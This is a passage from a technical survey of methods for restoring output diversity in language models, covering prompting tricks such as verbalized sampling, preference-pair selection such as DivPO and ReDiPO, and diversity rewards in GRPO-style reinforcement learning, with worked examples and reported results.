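This shows that a list with probabilities could encode the base distribution, but not that a model will write such a list. The researchers choose the values of $p_i$ themselves, and they acknowledge that this assumes the model can report the base distribution accurately. A complete list is feasible for the 50 US states but not for jokes, where five items cover a tiny part of what a base model could write.

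The proof also understates what plain lists can express, because it assumes that all their items differ. A list can show proportions by repeating items. For example, a list of ten coin tosses with seven heads and three tails describes a 70/30 coin without stating any probability.

The US-states test checks whether a model can report a realistic distribution. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the states with probabilities, and the researchers compared its average over ten trials with how often each name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a list that gives every state the same probability. Direct requests gave divergences above 14, presumably because they never produced most of the states.

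RedPajama is only a rough stand-in for a base model, though. Its counts measure how often a name occurs, whereas a base model's answers depend on how people reply when asked for a state. Washington is the third most frequent state in the counts, but it is also the name of the capital and of a president, and many mentions of Georgia must refer to the country. The researchers could have sampled an open base model directly. They describe the test as a proof of concept on a simple task.

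### Do the stated probabilities matter?

In the creative-writing tests, Zhang and colleagues ignore the stated probabilities and score all the listed answers equally, so a joke at 0.18 counts as much as one at 0.07. They also ignore the probabilities in the test on questions with many right answers, where they count how often each answer appears. In the proof, the advantage over a plain list comes entirely from choosing answers in proportion to the stated probabilities, so any extra variety in these tests must have another cause. Perhaps asking for a probability "relative to the full distribution" prompts the model to include less obvious answers.

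The wording of the request seems to matter little, which fits that explanation. The researchers tried seven versions, which asked for a probability, a percentage, a confidence score or a perplexity, and none was clearly best overall.

One experiment did draw answers by their stated probabilities. Models played people being asked to donate to a charity, and software chose one reply at each turn to continue the conversation. The table shows how far the simulated donations were from real people's, measured as the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

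| Method | Gap from real donations |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.390 |
| Plain list | 0.287 |
| Verbalized Sampling, five replies, choice by stated probability | 0.246 |
| Verbalized Sampling, model decides how many replies, equal chance for each | 0.198 |

Ignoring the probabilities gave the better match. The last two rows also differ in the number of replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities, but it doesn't support the idea that they restore a realistic distribution.

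*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by asking models to list all the answers they could think of, with and without probabilities, and sampling until there were 200 answers to each of 92 NoveltyBench prompts. Diversity coverage is the sum of the distinct answers' quality scores divided by the highest possible total. If 30 of 50 answers are distinct and those 30 average 4 out of 10 for quality, coverage is 120/500, or 24%.

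| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| List all answers, with probabilities | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 17.5% | 25.5% |

Adding probabilities lowered coverage for both models. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, it helped Llama slightly (89.8% with probabilities and 88.6% without, after 50 answers) but hurt GPT-4o. The two papers use different measures, and one also counts quality, so both could be right. But Liu and colleagues' result makes it hard to argue that the probabilities are essential.

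Asking for a list can also lower quality, so someone who wants one good story may be better off asking for only one. In the same study, a model picked at random gave 13.7 distinct answers in 50 when asked for one at a time and 27.8 when asked for all of them at once, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7. On the NoveltyBench prompts written by researchers, the listed answers were about two-thirds shorter. Answers later in each list also tended to be worse.

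### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Models are often much better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five simple targets, such as a 70/30 choice between two letters, and tried ten prompts on each. They measured the error as total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A has an error of 0.30.

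Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call. Some added examples, some named the model's bias, and some had it work through a sampling algorithm. Their average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The other two prompts asked the model to describe the whole distribution in one call, and both had an average error of 0.03. One asked for probabilities and the other only for a list of example draws, so a plain list conveyed the proportions as well as stated probabilities did.

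Asking the model to work through an algorithm fails because the model has to supply the random number itself. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. An ordinary random number generator doesn't have this problem, so it makes sense to have the model write the options and the generator choose between them.

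These targets make description look easier than it usually is, because the prompt states the distribution and the model only has to repeat it. In a harder test, GPT-4o had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 opinion-survey questions. Its error was 0.46 when it played 100 different people one at a time, and 0.22, which is still large, when it described the distribution in one call. Verbalized Sampling did about as well as the researchers' own prompt for describing the distribution.

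Smaller models may not manage even this. Arabi and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 100 distributions from five mathematical families. The same kind of error, after subtracting what a perfect sampler would show by chance, fell only from 0.589 to 0.518. The probabilities the model wrote down were no better than its draws, with a median error of 0.71 per list. Yet in a separate test, the model correctly named the distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time for most of the families they tried. So being able to identify a distribution evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can write out its probabilities.

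Zhang and colleagues warn that weaker models benefit less. In their creative-writing tests, large models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as small ones. Arabi and colleagues then trained their model to sample what it states, an approach that belongs with the changed training objectives discussed later.

### Choosing an intent first

Another workaround is to have the model first choose an intent, such as a joke about office coffee machines based on a misunderstanding, and then write the text. A developer can sample the intent at a high temperature and the text at a low one, so that an unlucky draw produces a strange topic instead of a garbled sentence.

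This helps only if the intents vary, and the same collapsed model generates them. The row "reason first, then one answer" in the earlier table is only a rough test of this, because the model plans before it writes but uses one temperature throughout. Planning hardly changed the variety of poems or stories, but it raised the average score for jokes from 30.0 to 39.9 and Qwen3 235B's joke score from 28.2 to 55.2. VS-CoT, which plans and then writes a list, did better than planning alone on all three tasks.

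The intent can also come from outside the model. A program could draw a topic from a long list and add it to the prompt, which guarantees variety in topics but not in how the model treats each one. Similarly, for surveys that need a separate answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options and the phrasing of the question for each call. This reduced the error by 21%, much less than asking for the whole distribution did.

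### Routing between models

If one model's answers are repetitive, a developer can send each request to whichever model is likely to give the most varied good answers. Liu and colleagues built such a router for 18 open models. For each model, a small classifier predicts from the request whether that model will have the highest diversity coverage. The router then collects 50 answers from the model with the highest score.

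On NoveltyBench's prompts from real users, the best single model reached a coverage of 23.8% and the router reached 26.3%, while a perfect router would have reached 33.0%. On the prompts written by researchers, which the router hadn't seen in training, its lead was too small to be reliable (39.3% against 38.6%). Splitting the 50 answers between the router's top two choices worked better on these prompts, reaching 42.2%, compared with 38.3% when the answers were split between the two models that were best overall. In a test on only ten prompts, using more than two models brought no further gain even with perfect routing, which is roughly what one would expect if different models give similar answers.

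OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model in its family, had the highest diversity coverage of any single model. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was only 3.0 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower coverage of 20.8%, with 24.2 distinct answers and an average quality of 5.0. Many mediocre answers can therefore score higher on diversity coverage than fewer, better ones. This makes the metric more suitable for brainstorming than for cases where the user will read only one reply.

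### Suppressing favourite names

Some repetition is easy to spot, such as the characters called Elara and Elias who keep turning up in AI fiction. The obvious fix is to ban those names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this and other fixes on 20 models, which wrote 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured repetition as the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

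$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$ and $N$ is the total number of characters. If ten characters include four Elaras and six people with unique names, the result is 12/90, or 13%.

Banning a fixed list of names made models repeat other names instead, much as GPT-4o moved from 42 to 37. The bans also led models to use more invented names, and more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries.

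Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own method, speculative naming, keeps count of the new favourites as they emerge. The model writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then uses Verbalized Sampling to propose five sets of names with probabilities. Software gives each set a penalty $s$, based on how often its names have appeared in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is higher. It picks a set with a chance proportional to

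$$\hat{p}\, e^{-\lambda s}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the stated probability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose Elara has a stated probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.2, while Marta has 0.2 and no penalty. With λ at 10, the weights are 0.07 and 0.20, so software picks Marta about three times out of four. It then adds the chosen name to the count, so Marta also becomes less likely if she appears too often.

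The chance of a shared name fell by about 95%, from 7.3% to 0.4%, and the names stayed nearly as natural as before. Placeholders and proposed sets of names reduced it by 89% without the running count. The count has to cover many stories to be useful, so it suits a developer producing a large collection better than a person asking for one story. It also works because software can recognise a repeated name. Repeated plots are much harder to count, and a model could still write the same story with new character names.

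## Can preference pairs be chosen to keep variety?

Users have to repeat a prompting trick with every request. A developer who can retrain the model can instead change which answers it learns to prefer, so that repeating a plain request for one coffee joke gives varied jokes. DPO suits this approach because the developer decides how to pair the answers used for training.

### Why the usual pairs narrow a model

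Developers often pair the highest-scoring answer in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. If the top two coffee jokes score 8.1 and 8.0, only the first counts as preferred and the second gets no reinforcement, although few readers would notice a difference in quality. In theory, the KL-penalised objective lets equally good answers keep the odds they had before training. But pairs made only of the best and worst answers don't show which answers are equally good.

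Rare answers are also often missing from the pool. If a model tells a joke 2% of the time, 72% of pools of 16 answers won't include it. A common joke may appear several times in slightly different words, which gives it more chances to get the top score.

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) tested ordinary DPO on three small chat models, using preference pairs whose two responses had a large gap in score. On NoveltyBench, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 5.16 distinct answers in ten to 3.67. When asked to name one style of combat sports, the trained model gave the same sentence about boxing all ten times. Olmo 3 7B lost only a little variety, and Qwen3 4B stayed at 2.56, perhaps because it had little variety to begin with.

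### Diverse Preference Optimization

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change only how they pick the pairs. Their method, DivPO, has five steps:

1. Draw a pool of answers to a prompt from the model.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Form a good group and a poor group. A threshold ρ, given as a percentage of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, sets how far below the top or above the bottom an answer can be.
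4. Take the most unusual answer in the good group as preferred and the most common answer in the poor group as rejected.
5. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

They tried three ways to identify unusual answers: low probability under the model, rare words, and an AI judge's opinion. The first nearly reverses typicality bias by picking the least typical of the good answers, but it uses probability under the tuned model instead of a base model.

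Suppose a pool contains these six answers to a request for a coffee joke, with invented scores and frequencies:

| Answer | Score | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee that got mugged | 10 | 40% |
| Sad coffee is a "depresso" | 8 | 15% |
| How Moses makes coffee | 7 | 2% |
| A rambling story about a barista | 6 | 1% |
| A pun with the punchline explained | 3 | 10% |
| A garbled sentence | 0 | 0.5% |

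Ordinary selection chooses the mugged coffee joke and rejects the garbled sentence. Training on this pair reinforces a joke the model already tells too often and discourages a sentence it almost never writes. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's good group contains the three answers that score at least 7, and its poor group contains the two that score at most 3. DivPO therefore chooses the Moses joke and rejects the explained pun.

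The selected pair depends on ρ. At 10%, each group has one member, so the pair is the same as in ordinary selection. At 40%, the good group includes the barista story, which becomes the preferred answer because it is the rarest, although it isn't very good.

The mugged coffee joke scores too high to fall in the low-scoring group at any ρ up to 50%, so it is never the rejected answer. DivPO can therefore make the model's most common joke less frequent only indirectly, by raising the probability of others.

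### How much variety DivPO restored

In the first experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, the model named more than 10% of its personas Astrid. The researchers drew 10,000 personas from each version of the model and divided the numbers of different names, cities and occupations by the number of personas in the correct format. The average across the three was 24% before training, 20% after ordinary DPO and about 45% after DivPO.

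The gap was wider when they kept drawing new answers from the model as it trained. DivPO reached 54%, while ordinary DPO fell to 9% because a model that repeats itself also supplies repetitive training data. The paper's abstract describes this as 45.6% more diversity, but the difference is 45.6 percentage points, and DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's. The untrained model's 24% overstates its diversity, because fewer than half of its personas had the correct format and a smaller sample usually contains a larger share of different names.

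Every correctly formatted persona had the same reward, so the good and poor groups were identical. DivPO could therefore prefer a persona with a rare name to one called Astrid. It can't do the same with the joke about the mugged coffee. This may be why its gains were so large here.

In the second experiment, each version of the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. It answered 16 times per title, so it could use at most 80 different words for each. The quality column shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the original model's. The DivPO rows use low probability as the measure of unusualness.

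| Training | Different words out of 80 | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 76% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 54% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

At a threshold of 10%, DivPO matched ordinary DPO on quality with slightly more variety. It needed a threshold of 30% to exceed the original model's variety, and at 50% its answers lost to the original model's more often than they won. The same reward model chose the training pairs and judged the results, so these win rates may overstate how much people would like the answers.

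The researchers also gave the words to the original Llama model and had it write full stories around them. With ρ at 30%, 16 stories contained 814 different words on average, compared with 708 when the words came from ordinary DPO. But they didn't train any model to write varied stories, and a wider vocabulary doesn't guarantee different plots.

### Giving unusual winners more weight

Another approach keeps every pair but lets some count for more. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply the DPO loss on each pair by the preferred answer's deviation, its average distance from the other answers to the same prompt:

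$$L = d_w \, L_{\text{DPO}}$$

Here $d_w$ is the rescaled deviation and $L_{\text{DPO}}$ is the ordinary loss on the pair. The rescaling sets the smallest deviation for each prompt to 0 and makes the deviations add up to the number of answers. Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 from the others. Subtracting 0.2 from each and scaling the results to add up to 4 gives weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. Pairs won by the most ordinary story then have no effect on training, and pairs won by the most unusual story count four times as much as pairs won by either of the middle two.

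The weights don't change which story won, so they don't reward an unusual story that readers disliked, but they also don't help one that narrowly lost to a common story.

Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same writing prompt, and used readers' votes to measure quality. They measured how far apart the stories were in meaning, in style, or in both. The best Llama version was nearly as varied as the human stories in meaning and slightly less varied in style. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports 23% more variety overall, with a 5% lower quality score.

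Five of the researchers also compared sets of four summarised stories without knowing which model wrote them. They judged the weighted model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time. Much of that lead probably came from the human-written training data, since the models trained on it without weights were also more varied than GPT-4o. The comparison with ordinary DPO better isolates the effect of the weighting. In that comparison, the judges found the weighted model more varied in 62% of cases and less varied in 26%, but they often disagreed with one another.

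The method needs many answers to each prompt. Quality fell when each prompt had at most four, possibly because a larger share of pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but lost some of the extra variety.

### Adding novelty and surprise

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to four qualities of the preferred answer:

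$$L = (\lambda_d d_w + \lambda_n n_w + \lambda_s s_w + \lambda_q q_w)\, L_{\text{DPO}}$$

Each λ sets how much one term counts. Diversity, $d_w$, is again the average distance from other preferred answers. Surprise, $s_w$, is the answer's perplexity under another language model, so it is high when typicality is low. Quality, $q_w$, is a reward model's score. Novelty, $n_w$, is the absolute difference between how far apart in meaning the answer's words are and the usual figure for that prompt, so an answer whose words are unusually closely related can be as novel as one whose words are unusually far apart.

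The training data come from more than 30 psychological tests in which people rated the creativity of other people's answers. Even with ordinary DPO, a model trained on these pairs produced more novel, varied and surprising answers than GPT-4o. Asking raters to judge creativity may therefore help preserve variety without a change to the loss.

Each weighted model did best on the trait it was trained for, but this is a weak test because the researchers used the same formulas in training and evaluation. Human judges also preferred the model weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise to all four comparison models, including GPT-4o, but the 320 judgements covered only one task and 20 pairings of models, or about 16 judgements per pairing. The judges found the model's answers slightly less creative when the quality term was added. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed more unsafe or toxic answers,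 even to harmless prompts. Their data include tests of malevolent creativity, which may partly explain this.

### Borrowing answers from the base model

A selection rule can't reinforce a joke that never appears in the pool, so Samuel and colleagues' method, ReDiPO, adds answers from the base model. For each prompt, they draw 16 answers from the chat model and 16 from its base model. The chat model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style while keeping the topic, and filters remove unsafe or low-scoring ones.

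They then pair answers whose reward scores are close and prefer the one that is less like its nearest neighbour in the pool:

$$D(y_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \text{similarity}(y_i, y_j)$$

With this measure, two copies of an unusual joke both count as redundant, whereas they could still rate highly on average distance. Pairing answers with similar scores also means that a good but common joke can be the rejected answer. A ReDiPO training pair could therefore have the Moses joke as the preferred answer and the mugged-coffee joke as the rejected one.

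The researchers trained on about 5,500 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions. They then counted how many of ten answers were distinct for each of the 100 prompts that NoveltyBench's creators wrote.

| Model | Base | Chat model | After DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
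| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the gap between the chat model and the base model. An AI judge's score for conversation quality fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10 for Qwen and rose slightly for the other two models. Llama followed checkable instructions 68% of the time, down from 74%.

Most of the gain came from how they chose the pairs. When they paired the filtered answers at random, Olmo's count was only 5.76. Without the rewriting step, it was 6.64. None of their four ablations leaves out the base model's answers altogether, so it isn't clear how much those answers add.

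The scores in a pair also don't have to be very close. ReDiPO allows a gap of up to 6 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 6-point gap means a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer 99.8% of the time, but Samuel and colleagues instead judge the limit relative to the usual spread of scores. Raising the limit from 1 to 6 increased variety and slightly lowered conversation quality.

Developers can also use the base model's variety without forming preference pairs. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) have a base model and a chat model write texts together. The base model supplies tokens where many continuations are plausible, and the chat model supplies punctuation and the more predictable tokens. Special markers enclose the base model's passages. They then fine-tune the chat model on 12,000 such texts, so that it learns to insert the markers itself and write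 more freely between them.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average embedding distance between stories rose from 0.31 to 0.46. An AI judge's estimate of differences in plot structure rose from 0.37 to 0.55, a gain of 49%, although the paper's introduction gives 63%. Human raters found the new stories more creative than the chat model's in 70.3% of comparisons. Training Llama on the mixed texts without markers already raised the distance to 0.44, so most of its extra variety came from the texts. The markers helped more with quality than with variety. Even with them, the score for how relevant Llama's stories were to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5.

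### Training on several successes at once

Every pair in these methods has one winner, even when both answers are good. Direct Diversity Optimization instead sets target odds between two good options. The method, introduced in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is for agents that carry out a series of actions, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated online shop.

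The researchers start from a successful run and return to a point partway through. A larger model proposes other actions from there and continues each one to the end to see whether it also succeeds. The target probabilities for the successful actions are the reference model's probabilities raised to a power γ of 0.5, which flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it. If the reference model takes one successful action 90% of the time and another 10%, the targets are 75% and 25%.

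For two options $u$ and $v$, the loss is

$$-p^* \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p^*) \log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

where $m$ is the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of $u$ against $v$. If $u$ succeeded and $v$ failed, $p^*$ is 1 and this is the ordinary DPO loss. If both succeeded,

$$p^* = \sigma\!\left(\beta(\gamma - 1)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right)$$

In the example, with β at 1, $p^*$ is 0.25 for the common route. The loss is lowest when the odds of that route have fallen from 9:1 to 3:1, so training stops changing the odds once they reach 3:1. Ordinary DPO would keep raising the odds of whichever route was labelled the winner.

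Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two kinds of game and the shop. They gave all the preference methods the same set of options and adapted DivPO to this setting. The last column shows the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

| Training | Tasks solved | Different successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66% | 0.36 |
| Ordinary DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
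| DivPO, by frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| DivPO, by probability | 69% | 0.33 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 76% | 0.40 |

Learning more routes also helped the model recover when something went wrong. When the researchers replaced an action in the middle of a successful run in one of the games, the model still finished the task 75% of the time, compared with 70% after ordinary DPO.

This works because a program can return to an earlier state and check whether the task succeeded, but no comparable check exists for jokes. A developer could count every joke that scores above a certain reward as a success, but the method would then depend on the reward model, as DivPO does.

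### When unusual answers are marked down or wrong

If reward models have typicality bias, these methods will exclude some of the answers they're meant to find, because a threshold can't distinguish a good answer with an unfairly low score from a mediocre one. In the coffee example, taking one point off the Moses joke would drop it from the good group at a threshold of 30%, and DivPO would choose the "depresso" joke instead. Raising the threshold to 40% would let the Moses joke back in, but it would also let in the barista story, which DivPO would choose because it's rarer.

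Rarity is also a poor guide to quality, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. "Lyon" would be a rare answer to a question about the capital of France, but not a creative one. Samuel and colleagues warn that using their method on factual tasks could encourage varied but incorrect answers. Even in stories, some of DivPO's unusual wording is doubtful, such as "luminesce interventions" and a creature called the "Chimarera".

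Length can distort the choice of pairs too. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) reports that common diversity measures and reward models both favour shorter answers, so it balances length as well as quality and diversity when selecting pairs. Training on only 3,000 of these pairs made the answers of Llama and Olmo 2 models more varied, with small losses or gains in quality.

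A model may also learn to vary only what the selection rule measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that story openings and emotional arcs still became uniform when training used methods meant to preserve diversity. A rule based on embeddings or rare words could miss this, since stories with different characters and settings can all move from grief to hope.

### Do the gains carry over to new prompts?

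DivPO did not add variety on NoveltyBench, although it did on personas and story words, where Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of request. This may be because DivPO cannot reject a good but common answer, or because its pool of answers had already lost its variety. Samuel and colleagues may also have chosen settings that suited it badly.

Deviation-weighted DPO increased variety on NoveltyBench but greatly reduced conversation quality. After training on Reddit writing prompts, Qwen3 4B gave 6.83 distinct answers in ten, compared with 5.88 when Samuel and colleagues used ReDiPO on the same prompts. The weighted version scored only 5.29 out of 10 for conversation, while ReDiPO scored 7.38. The weighted version was trained on stories by Reddit users, whereas ReDiPO was trained on answers in the chat model's own style. The loss of quality may therefore come from training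 an assistant on forum stories, not from the weights.

ReDiPO's gains carried over from its training prompts to NoveltyBench, but only in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers could test whether the selection rule or the source of the answers matters more by giving every method the same pool of jokes and stories, as Ko and colleagues did for their agents, and having people judge the results on kinds of request not used in training.

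## Can variety be rewarded during reinforcement learning?

DivPO and similar methods turn a pool of answers into pairs and train only on those pairs. Reinforcement learning can use every answer in the pool, because it scores each one and uses the score to adjust the model. If part of an answer's score depends on the other answers, training can reward a model for telling different coffee jokes.

The usual algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a reward model or a program scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

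$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that answer's reward. The original version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a model generates the same good joke for all eight answers in a group, they all receive the same reward and their advantages are zero, so ordinary GRPO doesn't penalise the repetition.

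### How DARLING scores a group

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mainly changes the reward. Its method, DARLING, uses a small classifier to identify which answers in a group have the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by that share.

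Suppose the four answers in a group are jokes about coffee, and two are versions of the same joke. Each of those two differs from two of the three other answers, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all three other answers, so their diversity is 1. The quality scores in this example are invented.

| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, DARLING |
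|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee that got mugged | 8 | 2/3 | 5.33 | +0.50 | −0.83 |
| The same joke, reworded | 8 | 2/3 | 5.33 | +0.50 | −0.83 |
| Sad coffee is a "depresso" | 7 | 1 | 7 | −0.50 | +0.83 |
| How Moses makes coffee | 7 | 1 | 7 | −0.50 | +0.83 |

If the reward measured only quality, training would make the joke about the mugged coffee more likely. DARLING makes it less likely, even though it's the best joke in the group. DivPO can lower the joke's probability only indirectly.

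### Results on writing and mathematics

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers per prompt. They counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench and measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred the models' answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length.

| Model and training | Distinct answers in ten | Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
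| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no further training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Part of DARLING's quality gain comes from leaving out the division by the standard deviation rather than from rewarding diversity. The GRPO models in the table keep that division, which gives a group of jokes scoring between 8.0 and 8.1 as much influence as a group scoring between 2 and 8 and so magnifies noise in the reward model. Without it, ordinary GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter model reached 52.6%, so more than half of DARLING's lead came from this change. The gain in variety depends on both the diversity reward and the removal of the division. GRPO without the division gave only 2.28 distinct answers, and DARLING with the division gave 3.35. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses a similar product of quality and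 diversity as a baseline but keeps the division, which may put that baseline at a disadvantage.

The NoveltyBench counts may also overstate DARLING's diversity. DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as the benchmark's own classifier, and those labels cover answers to the benchmark's prompts. Both classifiers may therefore wrongly count some of the extra answers as distinct.

The mathematics evaluation counts correct answers, so it doesn't depend on a diversity classifier. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second classifier judged whether two solutions used different strategies. The model solved 26.9% of test problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% after ordinary GRPO. With 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% at least once, compared with 53.4%. A 14-billion-parameter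 model solved 70.2% at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 60.0%. Trying different strategies seems to help a model find solutions it would otherwise miss.

### The problem of unusual nonsense

A garbled sentence differs from every joke in its group, so it always has the highest possible diversity, which is 1. Suppose a model tells the mugged coffee joke three times, each with a quality of 8, and writes one garbled sentence with a quality of 1. Each joke has a diversity of 1/3. If a developer adds diversity to quality with a weight of 12, each joke scores 8 + 4 = 12 and the garbled sentence scores 1 + 12 = 13. If the developer multiplies quality by diversity instead, each joke scores 2.67, which is higher than the garbled sentence's score of 1.

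Multiplication can favor bad answers because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every quality score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but the products become 4.33 for each joke and 6 for the garbled sentence. The method works only if bad answers score close to zero.

A quality gate avoids this by giving no diversity reward to an answer below a set standard, however unusual it is. With a reward of 0 or 1, as in mathematics, multiplication already works as a gate. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding diversity in all answers, or only in wrong ones, made the answers extremely long and sharply reduced accuracy. A length penalty limited the length, but accuracy stayed poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct answers prevented both problems.

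Adding the quality and diversity scores can work if the weights are right. Li and colleagues put the two scores on the same scale before adding them, and got 5.23 distinct answers and a 53.2% preference rate, not much worse than multiplying them. They chose multiplication mainly because it has no weight to tune.

### How the group average hides diversity

In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in combining GRPO with any reward of this kind. An answer that differs from the others in its group earns a higher reward, but it also raises the others' rewards by making them more diverse. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so the answer is penalized for raising the others' rewards.

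The effect is clearest with two answers of equal quality. Whether they are the same joke or two different ones, both receive the same reward, and both advantages are zero. The diversity reward then has no effect on which joke the model learns to tell. For a simple bonus based on the distance between pairs of answers, Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO keeps only this fraction of the intended weight in a group of $n$:

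$$\frac{n-2}{2(n-1)}$$

This is 0 for two answers, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it never reaches one half. A developer can compensate for the loss in larger groups by raising the weight of a simple bonus, but no weight fully corrects a reward that multiplies quality by distance.

Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits an answer with the change it causes in the whole group's reward:

$$A_i = R(\text{group}) - \frac{n}{n-1}\,R(\text{group without } i)$$

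Here $R$ is the total reward, recalculated after removing the answer. In the four-joke example, the total is 24.67. Without the Moses joke, the two mugged coffee jokes have a diversity of 1/2, and the total falls to 15. The Moses joke's advantage is therefore 24.67 − 20 = +4.67. Removing one of the mugged coffee jokes leaves three different jokes with a total of 22, so its advantage is −4.67. After adjusting for the different scales of the two formulas, Team-GRPO discourages the repeated joke about four times as strongly as GRPO.

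Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with both methods and the same reward, quality × (1 + 2 × embedding distance). Utility is NoveltyBench's combined score for quality and variety.

| Training | Distinct answers in ten | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
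| GRPO, groups of eight | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

Someone who reads only one answer would do slightly better with GRPO. Team-GRPO mostly preserved the variety the model already had.

DARLING avoided a collapse despite using GRPO's group average, perhaps because it trained with groups of eight and penalized repetition more harshly. It gives no reward to an answer that matches all the others, whereas an exact repeat still gets its full quality score under the reward that Gao and colleagues used.

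### Distance from the nearest answer

DARLING averages over the whole group, which can hide clusters of similar answers. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model to recommend a city to visit and then asked it 100 times. After ordinary GRPO, it recommended Tokyo 97 times. After training with a reward for the average distance between answers, it recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times.

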